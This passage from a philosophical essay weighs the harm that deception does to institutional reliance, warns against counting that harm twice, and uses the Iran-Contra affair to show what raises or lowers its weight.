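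The harm to reliance seems finite. Institutions need reports they can rely on because people get hurt without them, for example when a patient waits longer or an inspector misses a fault. Each of those harms is finite, and so is any total of them that an agent could expect. A large enough rescue would therefore outweigh it. MacIntyre's idea of truthfulness as part of a common inquiry makes reliance valuable for its own sake, but that does not make its value unlimited. People who love music for its own sake would still leave a concert to help somebody who had collapsed.

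### Counting trust twice

These objections don't defeat the presumption, but applying it can lead people to count the same harm twice. They often argue for a strict rule against deception because deceptions damage trust, then add that damage again when they judge a particular deception under the rule.

Suppose that a deception would do 12 units of good, 2 of immediate harm and 6 of harm to reliance. The good exceeds the total harm of 8. Now suppose the institution has a strict rule that the good must exceed the immediate harm by at least 6, because a typical deception does about that much harm to reliance. The deception needs 2 + 6 = 8 units of good, so it passes. Someone who adds the 6 units of harm to reliance on top of the rule will demand 14 and reject the deception, only because they counted the same harm twice.

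Defenders of a strict rule can reasonably reply that the extra strictness may rest on something other than trust. Bok thought that liars overrate the good they do, and an institution might require another 5 units of good to allow for this. The deception would then need 13 units and would fail, and nothing would be counted twice.

A rule may also account only for typical damage. If the deceiver is an intelligence service's sole informant, the harm to reliance might be 20 units instead of the typical 6. The agent can fairly add the extra 14, which raises the requirement to 22, but should not count the first 6 again because the rule already covers them.

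A veto avoids double counting because the agent in a protected channel does not weigh anything. Whoever drew the channel's boundary has already counted the harm to reliance once. A critic of North can also count the same harm twice. The law against lying to Congress exists largely so that Congress can rely on what officials say. Breaking that law and damaging that reliance are therefore mostly one wrong, and listing them separately makes his conduct look worse than it was. The breach may still matter in its own right to someone who thinks that officials owe obedience to the law as such.

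### What raises or lowers the weight

Harm to reliance should usually count as one harm among others. It should create a presumption against deception by agents whose reports other people act on, and it should rule out deception entirely in the few channels that have the features of a white flag. Where it is weighed against other harms, its weight depends first on how soon the institution could discover the truth by itself. A false date that a clerk could check against a train ticket does less damage than a false account of a conversation that nobody else heard.

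Whether the agent had honest alternatives matters almost as much. If he could have stayed silent, refused or objected, he has damaged the institution's trust unnecessarily, and he can't count the full benefit of the deception against that damage. Harm to reliance also weighs more when the deceiver is senior, because subordinates repeat what he tells them, as Motley did. It weighs more, too, when he deceives the people whose job is to stop him if he is wrong. North and his superiors hid the most from Shultz and Congress, who were the most likely to object.

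Harm to reliance counts for less if the institution would use a true report to do serious wrong and relies on similar reports for little else. It also counts for less if the agent plans from the start to correct the record. A deception that lasts a week and ends in a full confession leaves the institution with accurate files and some evidence that the agent will own up. In November 1986, after newspapers had reported the missile sales to Iran, officials kept telling Congress a false story about them, and North kept shredding documents. By then, disclosure threatened mainly the officials themselves.
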